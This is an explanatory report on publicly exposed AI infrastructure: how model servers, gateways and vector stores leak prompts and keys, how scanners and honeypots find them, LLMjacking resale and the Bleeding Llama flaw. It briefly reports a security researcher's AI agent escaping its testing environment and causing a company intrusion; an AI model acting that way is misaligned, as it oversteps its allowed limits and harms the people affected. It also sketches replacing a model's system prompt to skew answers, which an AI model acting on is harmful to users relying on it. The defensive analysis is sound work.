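# Exposed AI Infrastructure and Sensitive Data in LLM Logs as Security Liabilities for Organisations

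## What parts make up an AI deployment, and where does a prompt go?

A large language model (LLM) takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text, called the response. Organisations that run or rent a model usually add software that looks up documents, calls other business systems, tracks costs and forwards requests. Much of this software keeps copies of the text that passes through it. A prompt log is any stored copy of prompts and responses, even if the software's makers call it a chat history or a debugging record.

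Prompt logs tend to contain passwords and personal data, which makes them a liability, much like a mail archive. The liability grows when the software is exposed, meaning people outside its intended audience can reach it from the public internet. Several popular projects began as tools for a developer's own machine, and some still ship without a login.

### The path of one request

Suppose an employee asks the company's internal assistant whether a certain customer can leave its contract early and what the customer would then owe. The employee types the question into the application, usually a web page or a window in a chat tool. The application checks who the employee is, adds its developers' standing instructions (the system prompt) and earlier turns of the conversation, and sends everything to the next service. To do this it needs secrets, meaning credentials such as passwords, API keys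 and access tokens. It typically holds the password to its own database and a key for the next service. Most such applications also save a first copy of the conversation so that the employee can come back to it.

The contract was not in the model's training data, so the application has to find it. The application has the question converted into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a piece of text, and sends this to a vector store, a database that holds embeddings and usually the text they came from. The vector store returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to that of the question, in this case perhaps the termination clause and the fee schedule. Qdrant and Chroma are two open-source vector stores. A vector store needs few secrets of its own. Qdrant, for example, can work with an admin key, a read-only key and narrower keys for single collections. An intruder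 would mainly want the stored text. The vector store now holds a second copy of the company's contracts, cut into passages, and the permissions on the original folder do not automatically apply to that copy.

The question and the passages then go to an agent framework, which is software that lets a model call tools, run code and carry out multi-step tasks. To work out what the customer owes, it might fetch unpaid invoices from the billing system. One example is Langflow, in which users draw these workflows ("flows") in a browser. Langflow needs a credential for every outside service that a flow calls, and it encrypts these credentials before storing them. However, according to the database company EnterpriseDB, one key encrypts all users' credentials in the flow builder, so anyone who obtains both that key and the database can read them all. Encryption also does little against an intruder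 who controls the running server, because the server must decrypt a credential to use it.

Agent frameworks store a lot of data. Langflow's *Memory management options* lists database tables for chat messages, the execution history of flows, details of uploaded files, and traces. A trace is a step-by-step record of one request, often with the full text and the output of each tool, so it may well contain the customer's invoices. By default, all chat messages in a flow share a single session identifier, so questions from every employee who uses the assistant go into one conversation. An optional feature described in Langflow's *Manage memory bases* also copies chat sessions into a vector store, where later searches can retrieve them by meaning.

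The next part is the AI gateway, a service that receives an organisation's model requests, holds the provider keys and forwards the requests. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, offers one address for more than 100 providers. Each application or employee gets a "virtual key" with its own budget and list of permitted models. An administrator can cancel one virtual key without disturbing anyone else, but the gateway also gathers the organisation's most expensive credentials in one place.

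LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database. As of December 2025, it derived the encryption key from a separate "salt key" or, if the operator had not set one, from the master key, which is the gateway's top administrative credential. According to LiteLLM's *Security Best Practices*, the master key also opens the administrator's web page unless the operator has set a separate password. If the operator has set neither a salt key nor a password, a single string can therefore be used to administer the gateway, log in to its web page and decrypt the stored provider keys.

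The gateway's settings determine how much of a prompt it keeps. Its database stores a row for each request, and LiteLLM's *What is stored in the DB* lists token counts, cost, timing, and the model and key used. According to LiteLLM's *Getting Started with UI Logs*, the prompt text is not stored unless an administrator turns on prompt storage. LiteLLM then masks secrets whose format it recognises but stores the rest as plain text, and it does the same with cached prompts and responses. Records are deleted automatically only if someone has set a retention period, which is how long a record is kept. The setting that keeps one team's prompts out of the gateway's own log does not stop other connected logging tools from receiving them.

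By now the prompt contains the system prompt, clauses from the contract and perhaps the customer's invoices, as well as the sentence the employee typed. A log at the gateway can therefore reveal more than a log of what people typed into the application.

The last stop is the model. The company may run one itself on an inference server, software such as Ollama or vLLM that loads a model and answers requests to it over a network. Or the gateway may send the prompt to an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own servers and sells access to them. The customer then has no control over the provider's copies of the prompt, which are subject to the provider's terms. Ollama supports both arrangements. When a model runs locally, the company behind Ollama never sees the prompt, according to Ollama's *FAQ*. With Ollama's cloud-hosted models, the prompt leaves the company's systems, but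 Ollama promises to process it without storing or logging it. An administrator can disable the cloud features to prevent prompts from being sent to these models.

By the time the answer comes back, the employee's question may be stored in the application's chat history, the framework's messages and traces, the gateway's log and cache, and the provider's systems. Deleting the conversation in the application does not necessarily delete the other copies.

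### Ports, binding, and how a private service becomes public

Every machine on a network has at least one address, and each address has numbered ports. The port number determines which program receives an incoming connection. An endpoint is a network address where a service accepts requests, and one server often has many endpoints on the same port, each with its own path.

To receive connections, a program must bind to a port at an address, and the address determines who can connect. The address 127.0.0.1, also known as localhost, exists only inside the machine, so a program bound to it accepts connections only from programs on the same computer. A program bound to 0.0.0.0 accepts connections through all the machine's network interfaces, including the office network, the wireless card, and the public internet address if there is one.

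Ollama binds to 127.0.0.1 on port 11434 by default. An operator who wants to use it from a second computer changes one setting, OLLAMA_HOST, to 0.0.0.0. This is an ordinary need, and setup guides explain how to meet it. Drupal's *How to set up a provider*, written for users of that website software, tells them to open port 11434 in the firewall and then serve Ollama on 0.0.0.0. Ollama's local interface does not authenticate callers, so the change turns an unauthenticated local service into an unauthenticated network service, as *Expose Ollama on the Network* (2026), a tutorial from the hosting company centron, points out. The setting is the same for a home office as for a rented server. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study with the scanning company Censys, counted about 175,000 publicly reachable Ollama hosts over 293 days.

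A service bound to all interfaces may still be unreachable from the internet if a firewall blocks the port. According to Qdrant's *Security & Access Control*, a developer's own machine probably has a firewall in place, but a rented server with a public address may not. Office and home routers have also provided some accidental protection, because machines behind them often have only private addresses that outsiders cannot contact directly. That protection is unreliable. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that IPv6, the newer addressing system, allows direct communication between devices, and its survey of devices at the edge of IPv6 networks treats LLM tools on local machines as a new class of exposed service.

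Operators can make the same mistake with containers. Docker, the most familiar container software, packages a program so that it runs in isolation from the rest of the machine. Outsiders cannot reach the program's port until the operator "publishes" it, which maps it to a port on the host machine. Unless the operator names an address, Docker publishes the port on all of the host's addresses, and Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* warns that this is "insecure by default". Adding 127.0.0.1 to the publish instruction keeps the port local, although in Docker releases before 28.0.0 other machines on the same network switch could still reach it.

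The firewall may not help here either. Docker writes its own rules into the Linux firewall, and most firewall tools do not show them, according to the security company Tripwire. An administrator can therefore believe that a port is closed while Docker holds it open. Operators can end up in this position by copying commands from official documentation. Qdrant's quick-start command publishes its port this way, with a note below it that the resulting deployment is insecure and has no authentication. One of the container examples in Ollama's FAQ also publishes port 11434 without a local address, so copying it can expose the port without the operator ever changing OLLAMA_HOST.

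Tunnel services such as ngrok and Cloudflare Tunnel can also expose a local server, by carrying traffic from a public address to a local port. Ollama gives instructions for both. The server stays bound to 127.0.0.1, so checking its bind address would not reveal the exposure.

### What keys and proxies add

Authentication is how a service checks who is sending a request, and an unauthenticated service skips this check. Programs usually authenticate to each other with an API key, a long secret string sent with each request. The server described in Red Hat's *Chapter 12. Configuring API key authentication* returns an error if the key is missing or invalid. Anyone who has the key can use it, even if it was issued to someone else. A key also protects a service only if it is secret. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* reports that Wiz, a cloud security company,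 scanned 3,074 publicly reachable LiteLLM gateways in February 2026 and found that 294 accepted the default master key.

vLLM, an inference server for heavier workloads, has an optional key that protects only endpoints under certain paths. vLLM's *Security* lists many other endpoints on the same port that don't require the key. One of them runs the same inference functions as the protected endpoints, and others can pause the server or replace the model's weights. An operator who sets the key, tests the main endpoint and sees an unauthorised request fail would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the whole server is protected.

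For this reason vLLM's developers recommend a reverse proxy, a server that receives all requests for another server and forwards only those it accepts. If configured to do so, a proxy can encrypt the traffic, require a login, limit how fast anyone sends requests, and block every endpoint that users do not need. Ollama's FAQ gives a sample configuration for Nginx, a common proxy, that forwards every request to the local port without requiring a login. This solves a connection problem, but on a public machine it would expose the server as thoroughly as binding to 0.0.0.0.

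### Exposed, vulnerable and breached

A service is exposed if people it isn't meant for can reach it from the internet, vulnerable if its software has a flaw that an attacker could use, and breached if someone has got in or taken data. News reports often use these terms interchangeably.

A flaw in LiteLLM shows the difference between being vulnerable, exposed and breached. CVE-2026-42208 (a CVE is the public identifier of a known software vulnerability) affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. Under certain conditions, a caller without a valid key could send a crafted request that reached a vulnerable database query. A gateway running version 1.82 on a closed company network was vulnerable but not exposed. If the gateway was on a public address but ran version 1.83.7, it was exposed but did not have this flaw. Even a gateway running an affected version on a public address was not necessarily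 breached. LiteLLM advised operators whose gateway had been reachable from an untrusted network to check for a breach by reviewing the database's query history.

A stranger can use an exposed service that lacks authentication without exploiting any flaw. Sending a prompt to an open Ollama server uses it as it was built to work, so no update will fix the problem. The owner of an exposed store may also never learn whether a breach occurred and someone read the contracts in it. Qdrant's audit log, for example, which records each operation and the address it came from, is off by default.

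Defaults also change, so older advice about them becomes outdated. Chroma dropped its built-in authentication with version 1.0.0 in March 2025. Langflow 1.10 automatically signed in every visitor to the editor by default, but official releases now require a password. According to Langflow's *API keys and authentication*, an existing installation that explicitly enabled automatic login keeps it after the upgrade. The table gives the defaults for self-hosted versions in the projects' current documentation.

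| Component | Default access control | Secrets held | Text stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama (inference server) | No login; accepts local connections only | Key pair for its ollama.com account | None at ollama.com when the model runs locally |
| vLLM (inference server) | No key; the optional key covers only some endpoints | Its own API key, if set | Prompts in working memory; further copies depend on the operator's logging |
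| Qdrant (vector store) | No login; open on all interfaces | Its own API keys, if set | Document passages, with their embeddings |
| Chroma (vector store) | No built-in login; open on all interfaces | Credentials for sending traces elsewhere, if set | Document passages, with their embeddings |
| Langflow (agent framework) | Password in official releases | Encrypted keys for model providers, databases and other services | Chat messages, traces, run history, uploaded files |
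| LiteLLM (AI gateway) | Key for model requests; list of endpoints readable without one | Encrypted provider keys, virtual keys, master key | A log row per request; prompt text only if switched on |

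## How are exposed AI servers found, and how many are there?

Anyone who scans the internet can find a company's model server without knowing the company exists. IPv4, the older internet addressing system, has about 4.3 billion addresses, so a scanner that sends a million probes a second can try one port on all of them in about 72 minutes. Security companies, academics and criminals all run such scans. Published counts of exposed AI servers are mostly based on them, and the counts for Ollama alone range from 1,139 to about 300,000.

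A scan can show that a server is reachable, but not whether its owner meant it to be public. The "exposed" servers in these studies therefore include some that their owners made public on purpose, as well as many decoys.

### From an open port to a working model

A scanner starts by trying to open a connection to a chosen port on each address. An accepted connection is weak evidence of an AI server, because many programs use the same ports. In a September 2025 study, Cisco listed vLLM and two other AI tools under port 8000, which many ordinary web applications also use.

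The scanner next sends a plain web request and examines the reply. AI servers are easy to recognise by the wording, headers and error messages they return, and Ollama's reply includes the word "Ollama". Zenity Labs (2026), which ran decoy AI servers from February to June 2026, calls this kind of software "discoverable by design".

The scanner can then request the list of installed models, which an Ollama server provides without a login. Cisco saw some custom model names that revealed who was hosting the models. The last step is to send a harmless test prompt, and a real answer proves that a stranger can use the model. Many servers fail one of these checks, so a researcher who stops early reports a larger number.

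### Search engines and certificate records

People can find exposed servers without scanning for them, because Shodan and Censys scan the internet continuously and let customers search the results. Censys began in 2015 as a service for researchers and later took on commercial and government users (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025, *Censys*). Cisco took its list of addresses from Shodan and then contacted each server with an automated tool, which found more than 1,000 servers in the first ten minutes. Because Cisco was working through an existing database, that speed doesn't show how soon an attacker would find a new server.

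Censys scans all 65,535 ports, so moving a server to an unusual port does not hide it. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reported that over a quarter of Ollama instances were not on the default port. Some were on nearby ports such as 11435, and Censys suspected that their owners hoped nobody would look there.

Scans of IP addresses can miss some servers. One address can serve many websites, and a reverse proxy often chooses between them by the domain name in the request. A scanner that has only the address may get an empty page or an error.

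Scanners can get the missing names from public certificate records. A website needs a certificate to offer encrypted connections, and the authorities that issue certificates enter them in public Certificate Transparency logs. Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* describes a scan from early 2026 in which the security company Intruder used these logs. Intruder collected names that began with words such as "ai" or "llm", or that referred to popular self-hosted tools. This produced just over 2 million hosts with about a million exposed services. An administrator who gets a certificate for an internal assistant with such a name makes that name public, even if no web page links to it.

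### How soon a new server is probed

Evidence of how quickly exposed AI servers are found comes from honeypots, which are decoy servers with no legitimate users. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026), a paper on building such decoys, states, citing earlier work, that internet-wide scanners index AI services within hours. *Hollama* (2025), by the developer imfht, describes a small Ollama decoy that went online on 17 February 2025 and recorded its first visitor at about 4 a.m. the next day. The same address returned five hours later and requested the list of models.

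The search engines can be slower. *Inside the Scanners Hunting Exposed AI Infrastructure* (CyberDesserts, 2026) describes a decoy with 13 services that was online for 72 hours in May 2026. Shodan took about two days to index it and had listed only one of the services by the end, while Censys had listed six. An owner who searches Shodan on the first day and finds nothing has therefore learned very little. A handful of decoys is too few to establish exactly how soon the first probe arrives, but the results suggest hours or days rather than weeks.

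Probes continue after that, though often from few sources. Ollama decoys run by GreyNoise (2026), a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses produced 80,469 of these in eleven days. They sent innocuous questions, such as how many states the US has, to more than 73 model endpoints to see which models would answer. GreyNoise concluded that a professional was building a list of targets.

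Traffic to academic decoys was similarly uneven. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four Ollama decoys for 84 days in the summer of 2026 and logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. The typical address sent two or three requests, but one sent 63,690. About 65% of the addresses contacted only one decoy, so any single server's log shows only part of the scanning.

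At the CyberDesserts decoy, seven addresses using the same tools generated three quarters of the traffic. They tried 491 paths, many specific to AI software, on every open port they found. CyberDesserts judged the group was probably a commercial or research operation. The clearly malicious visitors were mostly looking for passwords and cloud credentials, and seem to have reached the AI ports only because those ports accepted web requests.

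### What the main counts measure

Most counts of exposed AI servers have focused on Ollama. SentinelLABS and Censys published their 293-day study in January 2026. In February, LeakIX, a company that scans for exposed systems, published *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026). In April, the security newsletter insecurestack repeated Cisco's Shodan search in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026). In May, the security company Cyera gave a figure several times larger in *Bleeding Llama* (2026), its advisory about a flaw in Ollama.

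| Source | Date | What it counted | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | September 2025 | Servers in Shodan's index, mainly on the default port | 1,139, of which 214 answered a prompt |
| Censys | September 2025 | Hosts on any port on a single day | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely decoys; about 1,500 answered a prompt |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | January 2026 | Every host seen at least once in 293 days | 175,108 in 130 countries |
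| Marr | Early 2026 | Servers found through names in certificate logs | Over 5,200, of which 1,652 answered a prompt |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Servers without authentication | 12,269 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Servers that Shodan labels as Ollama | Over 25,000 |
| Cyera | May 2026 | Not explained | About 300,000 |

The figure of 175,108 hosts is cumulative. SentinelLABS saw 36% of them only once, while 13% accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. Changing IP addresses probably also inflate the total. Internet providers often give home customers new addresses, and a scan that identifies machines by address counts the same computer again after each change. A machine that got a new address every week could be counted 42 times in 293 days. Elzer and colleagues cite a similar cumulative figure from Xu and colleagues of 152,137 Ollama endpoints over 362 days.

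These totals count the addresses that had a reachable Ollama server at some point over most of a year, so they are much too high as estimates of the number open today. SentinelLABS also identified a persistent core of about 23,000 hosts, which is close to the single-day counts.

### Better fingerprints look like growth

According to insecurestack, the rise from Cisco's 1,139 to over 25,000 is 22-fold, and better recognition by Shodan explains only part of it. But Censys found 21,100 hosts in the same month that Cisco published its figure, which suggests that recognition and search method explain nearly all of the rise. The two Shodan searches also differed. Cisco describes searching for a keyword in replies on the default port, while insecurestack's method note describes searching by Shodan's own product label, which covers other ports too.

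Later snapshots are in the same range. CyberDesserts compared Shodan and Censys on 11 May 2026 and put the number of Ollama servers at 25,000 to 30,000, and Elzer and colleagues cite a Shodan figure of nearly 20,000 in their September 2026 paper. So the number of servers reachable at any one time, including decoys, has probably stayed between about 20,000 and 30,000 for a year.

Cyera's figure of 300,000 is hard to reconcile with other counts. The advisory gives no counting method, and it states that Ollama listens on all network interfaces by default, which contradicts Ollama's documentation. Two months later, Censys counted about 294,000 addresses across 43 AI tools. Cyera's figure might be a cumulative total, but without a method, organisations can't use it to answer any questions they might have.

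### Decoys among the servers

Counts of exposed servers include honeypots, which are decoys that researchers run to study attackers. In the Censys snapshot, more than half of the 21,100 hosts were on a single Amazon network, and over 70% of the hosts there ran 49 or more services each. At Hetzner, a German hosting company, no host ran more than 26. Real servers seldom run dozens of unrelated services, so Censys removed every host with more than 45, which halved the count.

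That filter only catches crude decoys. It would miss those built by Elzer and colleagues, which open only the Ollama port, reproduce Ollama's delays and can answer simple prompts. Decoys may also have affected Cisco's count. Many of the servers Cisco found identified themselves as running Uvicorn, a Python web server, and Cisco treated this as a further sign of Ollama. But Ollama's server is written in Go and does not use Uvicorn. Some of those hosts may have been decoys, which researchers often write in Python, or other Python programs in front of Ollama.

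### Reachable, open and usable

About 14% of servers answered a test prompt in the Censys study, 19% in Cisco's and 31% in Marr's. The samples differ too much to support Marr's conclusion, based on the last two figures, that the problem is getting worse. Marr prompted only servers that listed a model, whereas about 80% of Cisco's servers had no model available. Marr's servers also had names and certificates, which suggests that someone had set them up for regular use. The Censys and Cisco figures date from the same month but differ by five percentage points, so a gap of that size can arise from method alone.

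A server that fails the test may still be open to abuse, since a stranger can install a model on an empty Ollama server. The test can also miss working servers that respond too slowly. Insecurestack checked current use instead, and found that between 8% and 12% of 254 hosts sampled in nine EU countries had a model loaded in memory. The rest were idle, but Ollama can load an installed model when a request arrives.

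So a reasonable estimate is that a stranger could run models on thousands of Ollama servers today. LeakIX's 12,269 is the most direct count of servers without a login, including those with no models available, although LeakIX does not describe any filter for decoys.

Just over 48% of the hosts in the SentinelLABS study advertised tool calling, a label which means that an installed model can write a request for a tool. Some other program has to carry out the request, and whether anyone has connected one can't be determined from the label. The label is therefore not enough to support SentinelLABS's conclusion that these hosts can run code and reach other systems.

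### Counts for other AI software

Marr's scan also covered Langflow, Open WebUI (a chat interface for self-hosted models) and Flowise (a tool for building agent workflows). It found more than 12,000 Open WebUI instances, of which 24 (about 0.2%) lacked authentication and were open to anyone. The same was true of 92 of the more than 2,650 Flowise instances (about 3%) and 25 of the more than 300 Langflow instances (about 8%).

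Counts of reachable instances can therefore look alarming even when most of them require a login. CyberDesserts reports about 63,000 Open WebUI deployments, which Censys recognised by web page title. That is five times Marr's number, but it includes every login page Censys could see, while Marr worked from a limited set of names.

Broader surveys also need to be read carefully. Hammouchi and Lenzini cite a study of 320,102 reachable LLM services across 15 kinds of software, which found that many lacked authentication and encryption. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, September 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN researchers found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an HTTP authentication gate. The remaining 98% were not necessarily open, because an application can also check users with its own login page.

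The best evidence of growth comes from Censys (2026), which compared its count with its own earlier data. It reported in July that more than 294,000 addresses exposed at least one of 43 AI tools, up about 60% from about 183,000 in October 2025. Langflow grew by 169% and LiteLLM by 97%. Snapshot counts of Ollama stayed roughly level over much the same period, so most of the increase probably came from other software. The Censys totals include services with a login, and better recognition of the tools may explain some of this rise too. The totals measure how much AI software outsiders can reach, and so how many systems are at risk when someone discovers a flaw that works without a login.

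### What an IPv6 survey can show

Scanners can try every IPv4 address, but IPv6 has too many. A single standard IPv6 subnet has 2^64 addresses, and a scanner sending a million probes a second would need more than half a million years to try one port on each. Researchers therefore have to guess which IPv6 addresses have devices.

Xie and colleagues sent probes into address blocks belonging to 164 internet providers in 73 countries and regions, and recorded the last device that replied on each route. They found 281.9 million devices, about three quarters of them in India. They then checked these devices for seven LLM tools in three stages, testing whether the tool's default port was open, whether the reply matched the tool, and whether the server disclosed a model. One device, which was running Ollama, passed all three checks.

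The number of model servers reachable over IPv6 is unknown. The survey's result of one in 281.9 million does not show that such exposure is rare, because its method finds mainly routers and gateways, and hardly anyone runs a language model on a router. A workstation behind the router can have its own public IPv6 address, which the survey did not set out to find. The check also covered only default ports, where Censys had found fewer than three quarters of Ollama instances. Xie and colleagues warn against reading the result as a sign that exposure is negligible. Their survey does establish that exposure occurs in this part of the IPv6 internet, and that an open port is poor evidence of an AI server.

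### Who owns the servers

The servers are spread over thousands of networks. SentinelLABS found that 56% of its hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, a category that includes home internet providers. When it grouped the same hosts by type of infrastructure, the largest cloud companies and the telecom or residential group each had 32%. LeakIX says its servers "aren't hobbyist setups on home networks" and names Amazon, Hetzner, OVH and Contabo as the top hosts. But those four companies account for only about a third of its 12,269 servers, and hobbyists rent cloud machines too. The SentinelLABS count is cumulative, so a home connection whose address changes can be counted more than once.

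The United States, China and Germany rank near the top in most of these counts, partly because of where data centres are located. Virginia, a cloud industry hub, has 18% of the US hosts in the SentinelLABS study. insecurestack attributes the roughly 7,600 servers in the EU largely to hosting companies that promote self-hosted AI to their customers.

Some exposed servers show signs of business use. One reply to Marr's test prompt came from an assistant connected to a company's cloud management systems, and others suggested that the servers handled medical data. In the insecurestack sample, a few dozen installed models were in formats meant for expensive data-centre chips. But insecurestack points out that an outsider cannot tell a student's project from a server that processes customer data for a regulated company. None of the counts shows how many organisations are affected.

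This also makes it hard to warn anyone. SentinelLABS could not classify the network for 16% to 19% of its hosts, depending on the method. Even when the network is known, it may identify only the internet provider. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports that for industrial equipment on mobile networks, the registration record often names the telecom company instead of the equipment's operator. A researcher who finds an open model server on a home or mobile connection may also be unable to reach its owner, while anyone who finds the address can still send it prompts.

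## What can an attacker do with an open model server?

Anyone who can reach an inference server that has no login can use its models, and on Ollama can also copy, replace or delete them. Attackers who know of a flaw in the software may be able to read other people's conversations and the owner's keys from the server's memory. Some flaws also let them run their own programs on the machine.

### What a stranger can do without any flaw

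The simplest abuse is to send prompts. The owner pays for the electricity or cloud rent, and employees wait longer because the attacker is using the same hardware. Some attackers also want privacy. A commercial provider can monitor its models for misuse, but probably nobody is watching a forgotten server. Techzine, summarising findings by Google's threat researchers, describes a group linked to China, UNC6508, that runs freely downloadable models on hacked machines to avoid such monitoring. An open Ollama server would let attackers avoid it in a similar way without having to break in.

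Ollama also accepts management commands from anyone who can reach it. The commands for creating a model and for uploading one to another server require no authentication, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), the official record of a flaw discussed below. An attacker can therefore copy the company's models to another server. This hardly matters for a model that anyone can download, but one that the company has trained further on its own documents may be worth stealing. An attacker can also delete a model, which interrupts work until someone reinstalls it.

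Replacing a model is harder to notice. An Ollama model can include a system prompt, so an attacker could create a model with new instructions under the name the company's application requests. The contract assistant would seem to work as before but might understate what customers owe. Most reported attacks have targeted computing power and credentials, so this is more a possibility than a documented pattern.

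Strangers may also be able to misuse the company's tools, even though a program separate from the model server usually runs them. A stranger who replaces the model could have the new one write harmful tool requests, which the company's agent framework would then carry out with the company's credentials. Many tools are also available through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools and data. If an MCP server is exposed and has no login, a stranger can call its tools without going through a model.

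### LLMjacking as a business

LLMjacking means using someone else's model server or model account without permission, often to resell it. The security company Sysdig first reported it in May 2024. By September, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) described sellers whose customers included people banned by their model provider and organisations in sanctioned countries. Attackers had at first used models that the victim's cloud account could already reach, but by then they were also trying to enable other models with stolen credentials, so a company could be billed for a model that none of its employees had ever used.

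Cohen and Fogel (2026), researchers at Pillar Security, described a scheme to resell access to exposed servers, which they named Operation Bizarre Bazaar. Scanners looked for exposed model servers and MCP servers, the operators checked which ones worked, and a marketplace sold access to customers. Techzine reports resale prices 40 to 60 percent below retail, a discount sellers can afford because the victims pay for the computing.

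Pillar's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions over 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026. In the longer version of their investigation, Cohen and Fogel attribute the sessions to several groups, including a separate campaign looking for MCP servers, although some news coverage counts them all as part of the resale operation. Because all the sessions took place on decoys, they show how much interest there is in exposed servers, not how many companies lost anything.

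A reseller using an open server gets only the models installed on it, at the speed of its hardware. A key for a commercial provider gives access to much stronger models and often far more capacity. In autumn 2026, attackers went after these keys in bulk by breaking into companies that store them for many customers.

In *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026), of the cloud security company Wiz, list nine platforms that disclosed incidents in October, and they had added three more by 3 November. They report that the attackers were looking for environment variables, which are settings that a hosting platform passes to a customer's program when it starts, and which often include API keys. According to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Breach* (2026), the hosting platform Northflank told its customers to assume that attackers had decrypted all their environment variables,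 and said that some had reported unauthorised use of their AI keys. Zeabur, another of the nine, is shutting down because of its breach.

These incidents may not all have one culprit. Read and McCarthy found no single vulnerability or supplier that linked them, and most of the investigations were still under way. Two of the companies blamed an attempt at distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If so, the thief may have used the stolen keys heavily as well as, or instead of, reselling them. Press lists of the autumn's breaches also include at least one that doesn't belong with the key thefts. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) groups the login company WorkOS with Northflank, but WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) traces the intrusion to a security researcher's AI agent that had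 escaped its testing environment.

### From a stolen key to 800,000 calls

Wiz tracked two of its customers' keys after attackers stole them from one of the breached platforms. Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone used each key to send one short request from a home internet address. The requests were part of a one-minute sweep that tested stolen keys from several organisations. The caller's request for Claude Fable 5.1 failed, but a second request for the older Claude Opus 5.5 worked.

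For the next few days, each key received only 14 to 120 calls a day. The calls on the two keys came about a minute apart, which suggested to Read and McCarthy that one automated job was checking that both still worked. A business that makes thousands of calls a day would struggle to notice these calls in its usage totals.

Heavy use of one of the keys began after four days. The attackers tried every available model once, looked up the account's usage limits, and started sending bulk traffic 22 seconds later. Over the next 30 hours they made about 800,000 calls, or more than seven a second, through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. About 90% succeeded. Amazon rejected only about 6% for exceeding a limit, because the key's permissions let the attackers spread calls over Amazon's regions worldwide.

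The traffic stopped when someone dealt with the key. Doing so during the quiet days beforehand would have cost the least, but a company that waits for an unusual bill misses that chance.

Attackers have other ways of getting keys. Google's threat researchers found that the most common starting point was an exposed or stolen cloud credential, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). Some attackers found keys in public code repositories. One group set up a web page that tricked people into pasting the access token from their logged-in session with a model service, which let the attackers bypass both the password and the second login step.

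### What it costs

Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports fraudulent charges from the worst incidents of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before they cut off access. Read and McCarthy cite social media posts by individual users about the OpenCode breach, reporting bills of hundreds to thousands of dollars.

Bills can differ so much because providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Suppose a thief makes 720,000 successful calls in 30 hours, as in the Wiz case, and each call sends 4,000 tokens and returns 500. If the provider charges $5 per million tokens sent and $25 per million returned, with no discounts, each call costs 2 cents for the prompt and 1.25 cents for the response, and the victim's bill is $23,400. A reseller charging half the retail price would take in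 $11,700.

The bill depends heavily on prompt length, and coding agents often send whole files and their earlier steps with every call. If the average prompt is 40,000 tokens and nothing else changes, the bill comes to $153,000, or about $122,000 per day. One stolen key could therefore account for the daily charges that Google observed.

The same thief would cost the owner of an open Ollama server much less. If the server runs on a rented machine at $3 an hour, the owner owes $90 for those 30 hours with or without the thief, and the machine could probably handle only a small fraction of the calls. The cost can rise if the server is signed in to a paid cloud service, or if the owner's system automatically rents more machines when demand grows. Otherwise, the data and keys in an open model server's memory are likely to be the most valuable things on it.

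### Bleeding Llama

The best-known flaw of this kind is CVE-2026-7482, which Cyera discovered in the way Ollama handles model files and named Bleeding Llama. A file in the common GGUF format contains the model's numbers, stored in large blocks, and a description of each block's size. Ollama can convert these numbers to a different precision, usually to make the model smaller. It reads each block, converts the numbers and writes them to a new model file.

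Versions of Ollama before 0.17.1 did not check a model file's stated size against its actual size. If the stated size was a million numbers but the file held far fewer, the server read past the end of the data into whatever came next in its memory. It then wrote this extra data into the new model file. An attacker could use Ollama's ordinary upload command to send that file to their own machine and read the contents. Ollama is written in Go, which normally stops programs from reading beyond their data, but the conversion code used a feature that turns this protection off.

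Cyera demonstrated the attack on a server with three users. The stolen memory contained users' prompts, other models' system prompts, and the machine's environment variables. The attacker needed no password and sent only three requests. A company that had turned off all prompt logging would still have been at risk, because a server has to hold a prompt in memory to answer it.

The attacker gets whatever happens to lie next to the file in memory at that moment and can't ask for a particular document or conversation, so Cyera exaggerates when it says that an attacker could learn "basically anything about the organization" this way. But the attacker can repeat the attack, and on a busy server new conversations keep replacing the old ones. A single key could also be enough to start the kind of spending described above. The risk is greater if engineers connect a coding agent to Ollama, because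 the files the agent reads and the results of its tools also pass through the server's memory.

The attack also works from inside a company. NewMaxx (2026), in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*, points out that a misconfigured guest network or an infected laptop may be able to reach a server closed to the internet. An internal server that the whole company uses may well hold more valuable conversations than a hobbyist's exposed server.

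### Sixty-eight days between fix and disclosure

Cyera reported the flaw to Ollama on 2 February 2026. Ollama acknowledged it on 25 February and fixed it the same day in version 0.17.1, but according to NewMaxx, the release notes did not describe the fix as a security update. The next day, Cyera's researcher warned Ollama that users would not realise how urgent the update was.

A CVE number would have alerted them, since many companies use these numbers to decide what to update first. Cyera requested one on 2 March from MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE system. Eight weeks later, Cyera still had no number and turned to Echo, another organisation that can assign them, which assigned one within two days. The public record appeared on 4 May, 68 days after the fix.

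During that time the corrected code was public, and a skilled attacker could have found the flaw by comparing it with the previous version. The release notes gave administrators no particular reason to hurry. Publishing a fix before the details is normal and sensible because it gives users time to update, but in this case most users didn't know they needed to.

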